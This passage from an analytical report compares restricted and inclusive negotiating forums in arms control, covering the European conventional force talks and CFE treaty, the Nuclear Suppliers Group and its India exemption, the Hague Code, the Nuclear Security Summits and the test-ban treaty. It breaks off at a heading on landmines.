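China was not a member of the committee, and the government in Beijing did not hold China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. It denounced the 1963 treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly, and it tested in the atmosphere until 1980. France also refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974. Neither country joined the non-proliferation treaty until 1992.

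A different forum probably would not have changed France's or China's position. France ignored its invitation to the committee. Eaton had explained in 1960 that a halt to the production of nuclear material would have stopped France before its own production had properly started. He thought the only way out was probably to help France become a nuclear power. China had the same reason to refuse limits before it had an arsenal.

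The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union could have waited for France and China to join the test ban. Under the Soviet draft of 1961, France could have prevented the ban from taking effect by not signing. In 1963 the three powers dropped that requirement and concluded a treaty, which left France and China free to test in the atmosphere.

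## Conventional force talks in Europe, 1973 to 1990

NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated limits on their armies in Europe without the neutral and non-aligned states, although non-aligned states had held seats in the nuclear talks of the 1960s, with little part in the drafting. The alliances' first talks ran from October 1973 to February 1989 and failed. Their second began in March 1989 and produced a treaty in twenty months.

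Throughout this period, the neutral and non-aligned states belonged to a wider forum, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Its 35 members were the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania. They negotiated other military measures, such as advance notice of manoeuvres. This case is the closest to a choice between a restricted and an inclusive forum, because both kinds dealt with the same armies at the same time.

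### Fifteen years of counting troops

The first talks, on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions, took place in Vienna and covered troops in the two Germanies, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Twelve NATO members and all seven Warsaw Pact members took part. France, which had left NATO's military command in 1966, did not take part even though it had troops in West Germany.

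The Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Chronology* sets out the opening offers. NATO wanted each alliance to come down to 900,000 troops, including 700,000 ground troops. As a first step, the United States would withdraw 29,000 soldiers, and the Soviet Union would withdraw 68,000 soldiers and 1,700 tanks. The Pact had more troops and preferred equal cuts of 20,000 on each side, then 15 per cent, which would have preserved its lead. It also wanted the limits to cover equipment and to apply country by country. NATO wanted limits on each alliance as a whole, partly because West Germany would not accept a limit of its own.

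According to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, the two sides reached a preliminary agreement on NATO's ceilings but could not agree on how many troops the Pact already had. In June 1976 the Pact supplied its own figures, which were well below NATO's estimates.

| Warsaw Pact troops | Pact's figure | NATO's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 815,000 | 956,000 | 141,000 |
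| Air forces | 182,000 | 224,000 | 42,000 |
| Total | 997,000 | 1,180,000 | 183,000 |
| Cut needed to reach 900,000 | 97,000 | 280,000 | 183,000 |

To reach the same ceiling, the Pact would have to cut almost three times as many troops by NATO's count as by its own. Outside observation could not establish which count was right, because satellite photographs can show tanks but not how many soldiers live in a barracks.

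The two sides came much closer on the first withdrawals. In December 1979 NATO proposed that 30,000 Soviet and 13,000 American troops leave. In July 1980 the Pact, which had already withdrawn 20,000 Soviet troops unilaterally, offered to withdraw 20,000 more in return for the same 13,000 Americans. In 1985 NATO stopped insisting that the two sides agree on troop figures before a first cut and asked for the withdrawal of only 11,500 Soviet troops, but it also wanted thirty inspections a year. By then the talks had included more than 420 plenary meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), and they still produced no agreement.

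This forum had many of the features that advocates of small forums recommend. It met mostly in private, dealt with one subject and included nearly all the states whose troops were in the area. It failed mainly because the Pact would have had to give up an advantage and allow inspections to prove that it had done so. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, NATO needed more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept.

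Neither side was in much of a hurry to reach an agreement, either. NATO governments got some benefit from the talks even without one, because they could tell American senators who wanted to bring troops home that a unilateral withdrawal would weaken the Western position in Vienna. Both alliances modernised their weapons while the talks went on.

### Inspections agreed by thirty-five states

The CSCE's first military measures were modest. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, and encouraged states to invite observers. These measures worked poorly, according to the historian Jonas Kaiser in Hechenblaikner and Brait's *Freedom and Security* (2026). Some governments gave notice late or invited nobody, and an Austrian journalist claimed that hosts had deliberately given observers faulty binoculars. West Germany admitted only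 observers accredited at embassies, and Poland complained that it could send none because its embassy had no military department.

The 35 states agreed on stronger rules at a conference in Stockholm that ran from January 1984 to September 1986. They had to announce military activities involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers from every other member if more than 17,000 troops took part. Any member could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union had previously called such inspections legalised espionage. According to FAS, this was the first multinational arms control agreement under which it accepted inspectors on its own territory.

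The inclusive forum had secured inspections before the restricted one had agreed on anything. This was partly because its terms were less demanding. Inspectors would check whether an exercise matched its description, which reveals less than counting an army, and no state had to cut its forces. Soviet policy had also begun to change after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. The Stockholm agreement counts against the view that states will accept intrusive inspections only from a few chosen partners, though it does not show that wide forums are better at verification.

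### A dispute within NATO

In April 1986 Gorbachev proposed large cuts in forces from the Atlantic to the Urals, an area that included the western Soviet Union. NATO replied in December by proposing two negotiations, one for the alliances on force levels and one for all 35 states on confidence-building measures. NATO members then argued for months over how separate the two should be.

The United States wanted the force talks outside the CSCE because it did not want neutral states to have a say in military matters. France feared for the independence of its defence policy if the blocs negotiated as blocs, and wanted all 35 states to take part. According to Matthias Peter in Hechenblaikner and Brait, the allies compromised at a meeting in Reykjavik in June 1987. The talks would formally belong to the CSCE, but only the alliances' 23 members would take part, and no other state could object to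 what they did.

The French president, François Mitterrand, reopened the question in November 1988, saying that the talks must include the twelve states outside the alliances. American, British and West German officials were furious, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French Stall New European Arms Talks*. The allies persuaded France with changes that Peter describes as fairly cosmetic. The Warsaw Pact had been content with 23 participants in the talks. The Western governments spent much of their effort negotiating with one another, much as Eaton had found in 1960.

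Placing the force talks inside the CSCE also tied them to human rights. The talks could not begin until all 35 states had concluded a review meeting in Vienna, and the United States would not agree to conclude it until the Soviet Union made concessions. At a hearing in June 1988, published in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Status of Conventional Stability Talks in Europe* (1989), the committee's chairman, Dante Fascell, listed the American requirements, which included the release of all political prisoners, an end to radio jamming and a large increase in emigration.

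Fascell doubted the arrangement was wise. He asked whether bringing force talks into the CSCE was "like putting an elephant in the bathtub", and whether giving them complete autonomy would separate them from human rights again. Stefan Lehne, an Austrian delegate whom Kaiser cites, thought the strong interest in force talks had helped the human rights negotiations. This fits what Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal conjecture, that wide participation creates more opportunities for trades. But the West could bargain with the start of the talks only once.

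### The mandate of January 1989

The 23 states initialled their mandate on 10 January 1989, after almost two years of consultations. Negotiating the treaty itself took less time. The mandate appears in the Vienna meeting's concluding document, which the OSCE, as the CSCE has been called since 1995, has published. The states justified restricting the talks to themselves by saying that their forces "bear most immediately on the essential security relationship in Europe".

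| | Force limits | Confidence-building measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits | 16 members of NATO and 7 of the Warsaw Pact | All 35 CSCE states |
| Subject | Land-based conventional forces from the Atlantic to the Urals | Military activities and exchanges of military information |
| Decision rule | Consensus of the 23 | Consensus of the 35 |
| What the other twelve receive | Meetings at least twice a round, and bilateral briefings | Full membership |
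| Form of the result | Internationally binding agreement | Politically binding document |

The 23 states met in private, and their proceedings were confidential unless they agreed otherwise. Even the journal of their meetings went only to participants, though it recorded little more than dates, speakers and decisions.

The twelve outsiders were entitled to be briefed on the talks but not to attend them. Under the CSCE's concluding document, they were to receive "substantive information", enough for each state to judge how the negotiation was going. The 23 promised to consider any views the twelve expressed about their own security. Each briefing was to last no more than a day, and the chair rotated among all 35 states, beginning with Sweden on 21 March.

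The mandate also gave the participants sole power to determine the results and to change the mandate itself. If the 23 ignored an objection, the outsiders had no formal remedy. Their best hope was probably to persuade one of the 23 to block a decision on their behalf.

Both negotiations opened on 9 March 1989 and met in separate rooms of the Hofburg palace in Vienna. The 35 states met in the morning and the 23 in the afternoon.

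### What the neutral and non-aligned states wanted

Nine of the twelve outsiders worked together as the neutral and non-aligned group: Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, Cyprus, Malta, Liechtenstein and San Marino. The other three were Ireland, Monaco and the Holy See. Kai Habel uses Swiss, Swedish and Austrian archives to show, in Hechenblaikner and Brait, that the nine disagreed about whether they wanted a seat in the force talks.

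For the neutral and non-aligned states, joining the talks would probably have meant limits on their own armies, which they regarded as purely defensive and necessary to protect their neutrality. Without a seat, however, they would have no influence on the most important military negotiation in Europe. A Yugoslav paper of November 1986 warned that the group could be "faced with a fait accompli" if it did not prepare in time.

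Sweden, Finland and Yugoslavia wanted to take part, with support from Cyprus and Malta. Switzerland firmly opposed this. Its diplomats thought the neutral states were too weak militarily to bargain over armies, and worried that military questions would crowd out the CSCE's economic and humanitarian work. Austria would have liked a seat but was prepared to accept "concentric circles". Under this arrangement, the alliances would negotiate reductions while the others observed, and all 35 states would continue with confidence-building.

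According to a Swiss report from April 1987, months of argument had soured relations within the group. At a meeting in Limassol that May, Switzerland moved towards the Austrian idea and proposed a formal link between the two negotiations. The neutral states would be briefed and consulted, and might help with verification. The others agreed after NATO reached its own compromise in June, and the group set out the arrangement in a joint paper in March 1988.

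The group eventually obtained the link to the CSCE, the briefings, the right to ask questions and comment, and full membership of the 35-state talks. The mandate gave the group no vote on force limits and no role in verifying them.

Habel concludes that all nine were satisfied with the compromise. He also finds that they were too divided to challenge the alliances, and could agree on a position only once they knew what the alliances would accept. Sweden, Finland and Yugoslavia may therefore have been making the best of a decision others had made. Switzerland did better, since it stayed informed and kept its army free of limits.

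The Swiss case suggests that states do not always object to being excluded from negotiations. A seat in talks on force levels normally comes with obligations, so a non-aligned state may prefer to stay outside, provided it is kept informed and the limits do not push its neighbours' weapons towards its border.

### The treaty and its ceilings

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in Paris on 19 November 1990. German unification the month before had reduced the number of participating states from 23 to 22. The text reproduced by NTI (1990) divides the signatories into two groups and sets the same ceilings for each.

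| Weapons allowed to each group | NATO's proposals, March and July 1989 | Warsaw Pact's proposal, May 1989 | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 28,000 | 28,000 | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 16,500 | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,700 | 1,500 (strike aircraft only) | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,900 (all combat helicopters) | 1,700 (all helicopters) | 2,000 |

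A fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the ceiling for armoured combat vehicles as 36,000. This is apparently a misprint, since the treaty's preamble gives a combined total of 60,000 for the two groups.

No single country could hold more than about a third of the weapons allowed to both groups, a rule that mainly affected the Soviet Union. The treaty also set lower ceilings for particular regions, so that neither side could mass its weapons in central Europe. Signatories had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to make the reductions, and inspectors could visit sites to check. The signatories finished in November 1995, having destroyed about 50,000 weapons, according to the OSCE's *Joint Consultative Group*.

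Some of these terms directly affected states that had no say in them. Finland, for example, bordered the Soviet Union's Leningrad Military District. The treaty let the Soviet Union store up to 600 tanks and 400 artillery pieces in the southern part of that district, in addition to those in active units.

The 35-state talks ended two days before the treaty was signed, when the CSCE adopted the Vienna Document 1990. Under the document, members exchange information every year about their forces, weapons and military budgets. The negotiators had also brought together the military chiefs of all 35 states for a seminar on doctrine. The neutral and non-aligned states had an equal part in this work, but the document did not limit the size of any state's army.

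### The forum and the change in Soviet policy

Restricting the forum cannot explain why the later talks produced a treaty and the earlier ones failed, because both forums were restricted. Both times, only alliance members negotiated force levels, and they met in private in the same city. If anything, the successful forum was slightly less restricted, because France, Spain, Portugal and Iceland had joined.

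The biggest difference was in Soviet policy. In 1986 and 1987 Gorbachev acknowledged that NATO could reasonably see the larger Soviet forces as a threat, and accepted that the side with more weapons should cut more. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks whatever NATO did. Kaiser attributes this largely to economics, since Gorbachev's domestic reforms needed money that was tied up in the army and the arms industry.

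The timing helps to separate this change from the revolutions of 1989, because the Warsaw Pact made its most important concession while it was still intact. By 23 May it had accepted NATO's figures for tanks and armoured vehicles, less than eleven weeks after the talks opened and almost six months before the Berlin Wall fell.

The revolutions probably hastened the rest of the negotiations, but they also made some of the work obsolete. In September 1990 the United States gave up on a joint limit for American and Soviet troops because Soviet forces were already leaving. By then Hungary's parliament had voted 232 to 0 to begin negotiating the country's exit from the Warsaw Pact.

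The new talks were also better designed. They limited weapons, which are easier to count than soldiers, and covered Soviet territory as far as the Urals, so a tank withdrawn from East Germany to Ukraine still counted. These improvements changed what the talks covered, and negotiators could have made them in a forum of any size.

It is harder to say whether all 35 states could have concluded the same treaty. The consensus rule would have required Switzerland's agreement, and Switzerland opposed taking part. The negotiators would also have had to decide how to count neutral armies in a balance between two sides. They could perhaps have included neutral states without limiting their forces, in line with Gilligan's argument for unequal obligations, but the United States did not want them in the talks. Restricting the talks probably made the treaty easier to write once the Soviet position had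 changed, but there is little sign that it helped change that position.

### Limits built on two blocs

At France's insistence, the treaty calls each side a "group of States Parties" and lists its members, rather than naming NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Since the obligations belonged to individual states, the treaty could survive the Pact's dissolution in 1991. When the Soviet Union broke up, the successor states with territory in the treaty area divided the Soviet allowance among themselves at Tashkent in May 1992. The division of Czechoslovakia then brought the number of parties to 30.

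Because the treaty limited equipment only within a set area, the Soviet Union could avoid destroying weapons by moving them out of it. Before signing, it moved 57,300 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, more than all the parties together later destroyed under the treaty. It also transferred three army divisions to the navy, whose equipment the treaty did not cover. In June 1991 it agreed to eliminate at least 14,500 of the relocated pieces and to count the divisions' equipment against its allowance.

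Russia complained from 1993 that the regional ceilings for its northern and southern districts no longer suited its situation, and the parties relaxed them in 1996. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, but their tanks still counted towards the eastern group's ceiling, so equal ceilings for the two groups no longer meant a balance between NATO and Russia.

That November the parties signed an agreement to replace the group ceilings with limits for each country and its territory. All 30 had to ratify it, but NATO members refused to do so until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and the agreement never took effect. It would also have let other European states join, which the original treaty did not allow. Without it, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania entered NATO in 2004 with no limits under the treaty, and Russia also objected to this.

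The CSCE's confidence-building measures were easier to adapt. Members revised them in 1992 and 1994 and extended them to the new states of Central Asia. This was easier partly because there were no blocs to redefine, but also because the measures demanded much less, so their flexibility only partly supports the case for wide membership.

Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine. The NATO members that were parties responded by suspending the treaty. Setting national limits from the beginning would have avoided much of the argument over adaptation, but it would not have settled the disputes over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, and the limits probably would not have survived the invasion of Ukraine.

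## Supplier groups and nuclear security summits

The treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited only the states that negotiated it. Groups of countries that export nuclear or missile technology also write rules among themselves, but their rules affect what non-members can buy. The most important of these groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 members and applies its guidelines to customers worldwide.

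### The founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's nuclear test of May 1974 used plutonium produced in a Canadian-supplied reactor with American heavy water. India had not signed the NPT, and the treaty's export rules had gaps. They allow sales of nuclear material and specially designed equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They do not cover technology, such as reactor designs, or equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses. Since 1971, a group of exporters called the Zangger Committee had been listing equipment that required safeguards. France, a major exporter that had also not signed the NPT, was not a member.

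American records in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) show how Kissinger, then Secretary of State, tried to fill the gaps. His advisers proposed either a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states or a larger, well-publicised conference, and he chose the discreet meeting. France had to attend, because Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France, and other exporters might ignore common rules if France undercut them. French officials feared seeming to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves and being pressured by the other members. Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, and France agreed to join. The seven founders, who also included Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975.

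The group decided by consensus, which limited what it could do. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, under which exporters would sell only to states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities, not just the imported plant. France opposed this, so the 1975 guidelines left it out. Under the guidelines, suppliers were instead asked to show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can yield material for a bomb.

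The group did not meet between 1978 and 1991, partly because of the same disagreement. It adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992, after the Gulf War had revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme and in the same year that France joined the NPT. A committee at the 1990 NPT review, a much larger forum, had already recommended the rule. Having few members evidently did not help the suppliers much in reaching agreement while an important exporter objected.

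### What the guidelines require

The group explains its rules in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). One set of guidelines covers goods made for nuclear use, which are listed on a "trigger list", so called because exporting them triggers a requirement for safeguards. A second set, added in 1992, covers dual-use goods.

A non-nuclear state that wants to buy a reactor from a member must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, give formal assurances to the exporting government and protect the plant against theft. It also needs the exporter's consent before passing on the most sensitive items. Even if the buyer meets these conditions, the exporter should refuse unless satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

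The guidelines are not legally binding. Members apply them through national law and make their own licensing decisions. But when a member refuses to export a dual-use item, it notifies the others, and they must consult it before approving such a sale. This makes it harder for a buyer to get an item from one member after another has refused to export it.

Members that import nuclear goods must give the same assurances as outsiders. Unlike outsiders, any member can block a change in the rules. Admitting a new member or inviting an observer also requires consensus, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

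### Whether the group is a cartel

Many non-aligned governments believe these controls infringe their rights. In its *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025), the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on an "inalienable right" to import nuclear equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, and wanted proliferation dealt with through universal agreements that all states negotiate.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is not a cartel in the strict sense, because it neither fixes prices nor limits output. The term is fairer as a description of how members coordinate their refusals to supply. The group acknowledges complaints that it imposes requirements on states that had no part in writing them. It replies that members have refused few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. That record is hard for outsiders to check, and it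 omits buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has clearly closed some gaps in the NPT by covering technology and dual-use goods. Many states have aligned their export controls with its guidelines, according to the group's *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026). It is harder to say how many weapons programmes the group has stopped. Its first guidelines did not prevent Iraq from buying dual-use goods and using them to make equipment on the trigger list. An American official also observed in the 1970s that export rules cannot stop a country from developing its own technology.

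Adding members would bring more exporters under the rules but make consensus harder. The European Leadership Network's *Reforming the London Club* (2023) reports that tensions between members had already made the guidelines and control lists difficult to amend. The group still changed its lists after each annual meeting from 2023 to 2025.

### The exemption for India

India could not meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition of full-scope safeguards without giving up its nuclear weapons. In 2005 the United States and India agreed to pursue civil nuclear cooperation, which required an exception to this condition. The group considered an American draft in Vienna on 4–6 September 2008 and adopted it by consensus, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). Members could then sell to Indian civilian plants that were under IAEA safeguards.

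In return, India promised to separate its civilian from its military facilities and to accept broader IAEA inspection powers in the civilian ones. It also agreed to follow the group's guidelines and not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology. Some of these commitments were new, but the statement also credited India with "continuing" its moratorium on nuclear tests, and India did not have to limit its arsenal.

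The episode shows that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controlled something India wanted, as a group of advanced-chip exporters might in AI. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008) welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". The group's members gave India access to nuclear trade in return for better export controls and inspection of civilian plants, which were much smaller concessions than the disarmament their own rule implied.

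India also gained some influence over the rules. According to NonPro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), the members asked their chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines. The statement contains no comparable promise to other non-members, including those that had given up the option of building nuclear weapons.

Critics thought the exemption rewarded a state for staying outside the NPT. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, deplored what it called strong-arm American pressure on six governments that had opposed the deal, and said the exemption violated the treaty. The exemption kept the safeguards on exported goods that the treaty's text requires. WILPF's objection is stronger if one includes the principles that NPT parties adopted in 1995, which made new supplies to non-nuclear states conditional on full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.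 Members of the supplier group had helped to adopt that condition, then set it aside for one country without asking the other NPT parties.

India later applied to join. The group discussed the application in Seoul in June 2016 but took no decision, and said it would keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). The Express Tribune (2016) reported that 47 of the 48 members had supported India and that China led the opposition, but The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest* also named Switzerland and Austria as unwilling to relax the criteria. Because the group meets in private, outsiders cannot easily tell whether China was the only opponent or whether its opposition let others avoid stating theirs.

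India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group was still open in June 2026, when Slovakia promised India a "constructive approach", according to Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* (2026). When the group exempted India from its trade restrictions in 2008, it gave up most of what it could have offered in return for further Indian restraint. Membership would still be valuable to India because it could then veto Pakistan's application and any attempt to withdraw its own exemption.

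### A missile code open to every state

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of missile exporters, in 1987. Its members drafted a code of conduct on ballistic missiles and invited other governments to discuss it at meetings in Paris and Madrid in 2002. They opened the finished text to all states in The Hague that November. Ninety-three states subscribed at the launch, and more than 140 have now done so.

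The commitments in the Hague Code of Conduct are fairly limited. Subscribers agree to show restraint in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles, to describe their missile and space-launch policies every year, and to give notice of launches. The code is politically rather than legally binding, bans no missile and does not cover cruise missiles.

China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia have not subscribed to the code. The number of subscribers greatly overstates the code's breadth, because several of these states have large or growing missile forces, and promising notice of missile launches is much easier for states that have no missiles.

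Critics objected that a suppliers' club had written the code outside the United Nations, and that the code ignored cruise missiles and did little to help countries with peaceful space programmes. Iran promoted a separate process at the UN, where panels of government experts studied missiles in general. These complaints may have been sincere, but a government that wanted to test missiles without announcing the tests had reason to reject the code no matter who had written it.

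The cases of Brazil and India suggest that authorship was only part of the difficulty. Brazil belongs to the missile club but has not subscribed to the code. India stayed out of the code for more than thirteen years, then subscribed in June 2016 and joined the club later that month. It had no part in writing the code, but it wanted to join the club and apparently thought that subscribing would help. China could block India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but not to the missile club, because China was not a member of the club.

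### The Nuclear Security Summits

The United States began the Nuclear Security Summits in 2010 to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. National leaders met four times, the last in 2016. Matchett (2018), in *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit*, interviewed Gary Samore and Laura Holgate, two American officials who had worked on the summits.

Washington decided whom to invite. Samore said it wanted to concentrate on "the countries that really count", and the officials feared that a larger meeting would bring in spoilers and side issues. The organisers first aimed for 25 states, but the list grew to 53. Holgate said they deliberately chose states that differed in region, ideology and nuclear status, partly because a diverse list would make it easier to explain why some states were missing.

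The participating states estimated that they controlled almost 98 per cent of the world's nuclear material. This figure does not measure how much material the summits made secure. Most weapons-usable material is in military stocks, which the summits largely did not address. Russia, which holds one of the two largest stocks, did not attend the 2016 summit.

Matchett credits the summits with removing more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from civilian use. This was less than 0.2 per cent of world stocks, which exceed 1,000 tonnes. It was still useful, because the material could have made about 60 weapons. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and less plutonium is needed. Some of the material might have been removed without the summits, though Matchett thinks the attention of national leaders accelerated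 the work.

The summits produced their main results without consensus. Groups of willing states made joint commitments, which diplomats called "gift baskets", and the statements that every participant had to approve were very general, so a reluctant state could do little damage. Holgate estimated that an open invitation would have attracted only about ten more states. Matchett accepts that there was a case for excluding Iran or Cuba, whose aims differed sharply from Washington's, but finds the exclusion of Portugal or Bulgaria harder to justify.

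In 2016 the participants tried to pass their work to five existing bodies, including the IAEA and the United Nations. They also published several gift baskets through the IAEA so that other states could join. Of three major texts, only one attracted any states that had not taken part in the summits. The text most closely linked to the summits did worst, despite the best-documented recruiting effort. Officials who promoted it reported that some countries hesitated because it came from the summits. Norway presented a 2018 conference on highly enriched uranium as separate from the summits, partly to avoid this criticism.

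Several states also blocked references to the summits in IAEA statements. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador, said in 2016 that "in Vienna we cannot mention the Nuclear Security Summit" because delegations that had not been invited would object.

Matchett compared Non-Aligned Movement members that had been invited with those that had not. Egypt and Brazil, which took part, did not criticise strongly, while excluded members led the criticism. The comparison is suggestive, but the United States decided whom to invite, and some of the states it left out would probably have criticised an American project anyway. The reports of hesitation over the text's origin are better evidence that exclusion itself did some harm.

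### Groups inside and outside wider institutions

*Minilateralism and effective multilateralism in the global nuclear order* (Dee, 2024) classifies small groups by where they work. An "inside" group works within a wider institution. One example is the New Agenda Coalition, six non-nuclear states from several regions that submit joint papers on disarmament to NPT meetings. An "outside" group makes decisions in its own forum, bypassing states that might block them.

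Groups can also move work between a treaty's own meetings and separate forums. Dee calls the Zangger Committee "outside-inside" because it meets separately but reports regularly to NPT reviews. Dee uses "inside-outside" for the sixteen governments that began working on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons within the NPT, then took the subject to their own conferences and eventually to the General Assembly negotiations on a ban treaty.

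Dee argues that inside groups win acceptance more easily because their members come from different regions and they submit their ideas to everyone for debate. Outside groups meet in private, usually led by nuclear powers, and struggle when they later seek wider support.

The summits fit this prediction well, although Dee leaves them out of her main list because they had ended. Participants worked outside the existing institutions for six years, then met resistance when they tried to move their work into those institutions.

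Dee classes the Nuclear Suppliers Group as outside, but the label fits it less well, and Dee notes in passing that it has some inside features. The IAEA publishes the group's guidelines, an NPT review helped to revive it, and its chair reported to the 2026 review. By these measures it differs from the Zangger Committee only in degree, yet the complaints continue because non-members want a say in its decisions, which reports do not give them.

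Dee does not classify the Hague Code, but it most resembles an outside-inside case because it started outside the UN and General Assembly resolutions later supported it. Its record suggests that a text that starts in a club can win broad acceptance but may still fail to bind the states whose participation matters most.

It is hard to tell from Dee's evidence how much a group's position matters. Non-nuclear states lead nearly all the inside groups, while nuclear powers, usually including the United States, lead nearly all the outside ones, so other governments may object to a group's leaders rather than its position. Her evidence that inside groups have a good reputation also comes partly from interviews with their own diplomats.

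Acceptance also did not guarantee results. Dee reports that the nuclear powers have largely failed to carry out the disarmament steps that NPT parties agreed to in 2000 and 2010. The inside groups had little to withhold from the nuclear powers, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group could withhold nuclear goods from India.

### Costs of exclusion

Some of the drawbacks that critics attribute to these clubs are well documented, but others depend on a guess about what would have happened in a more open forum.

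| Cost | Observed | Alleged or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to adopt | Excluded states joined only one of three summit texts; several missile powers rejected the Hague Code | That the missile powers would have accepted a code drafted at the UN |
| Loss of follow-up | States kept the summits out of IAEA statements, and Norway distanced its conference from them | That nuclear material is less secure as a result |
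| Alternative suppliers | A network based in Pakistan sold centrifuge technology | That Pakistan's exclusion from the suppliers' group caused the sales |
| Damage to the NPT | Members and campaigners objected to India's exemption | That it has led any state to reconsider its own commitments |

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold technology for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea until it came to light in 2003 and 2004. Pakistan was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the network also bought parts from companies in member countries. Weak enforcement by members was therefore part of the problem, and admitting Pakistan might not have prevented the sales.

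China's reactor sales to Pakistan are also disputed. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an earlier agreement covered them. Critics linked these sales to the exemption that the United States obtained for India in 2008. The exemption probably made it harder for other members to object, but China had been supplying Pakistan long before then.

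Matchett proposes letting any willing state subscribe to a set of principles, so that nobody decides who is invited. This would probably have avoided some of the resentment over the summits, with little downside if only ten more states had come. It is less promising where outsiders object to the principles themselves. The Hague Code was open to every state from its launch, and the governments that refused it complained about who had written it and what it left out.

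## Cases where one subject went to two forums

The Hague Code alone cannot show whether the governments that rejected it would have accepted the same terms from another forum. Cases where governments took one subject to two forums are a better test, and they include nuclear tests, landmines, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. But the two forums rarely differed only in membership, because their decision rules often differed too.

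### Nuclear tests

The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from January 1994 to August 1996. The conference had about 40 members for most of that time and 61 by the end, including all five recognised nuclear powers and India. It decided by consensus. The treaty bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground, where the 1963 treaty had allowed them. It provides for a worldwide network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and for on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve.

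India had called for an end to testing since 1954, but it rejected this text. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and complained that they could still improve their weapons by computer simulation. It also objected to the clause on entry into force. Britain, China and Russia did not want to be bound unless India, Pakistan and Israel were bound too, so the treaty requires ratification by 44 states with nuclear reactors. India saw this as pressure to join a treaty it had refused. In August 1996 it blocked the text, and then a report that would have sent the text to the General Assembly.

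Australia got around this by submitting the same text to the Assembly as a draft resolution, which needed only a vote. On 10 September, three weeks after India's last objection in Geneva, the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

The Assembly had three times as many members as the Conference, but its different decision rule fairly clearly explains the different outcome. India sat in both bodies and could have blocked the treaty again if the Assembly had required consensus. The Conference would almost certainly have adopted the treaty if it had decided by vote. The comparison cannot show whether a wider membership would have written a better treaty, because the Assembly only approved the Conference's draft.

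The vote removed India's veto in the Conference but left its veto over the treaty's entry into force. The treaty requires ratification by the 44 states with reactors that belonged to the Conference on 18 June 1996 and took part in its work that year, so a seat in the restricted forum gave each of them a veto. Israel and North Korea had been members for one day. Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

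Because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, nobody can demand an inspection of a suspected test site, although most of the monitoring network is working. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The five recognised nuclear powers announced no tests in the quarter-century after the UN General Assembly voted to adopt the treaty in 1996. The treaty may have helped, but all five had stopped testing before they signed it, China only eight weeks before.

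### Landmines

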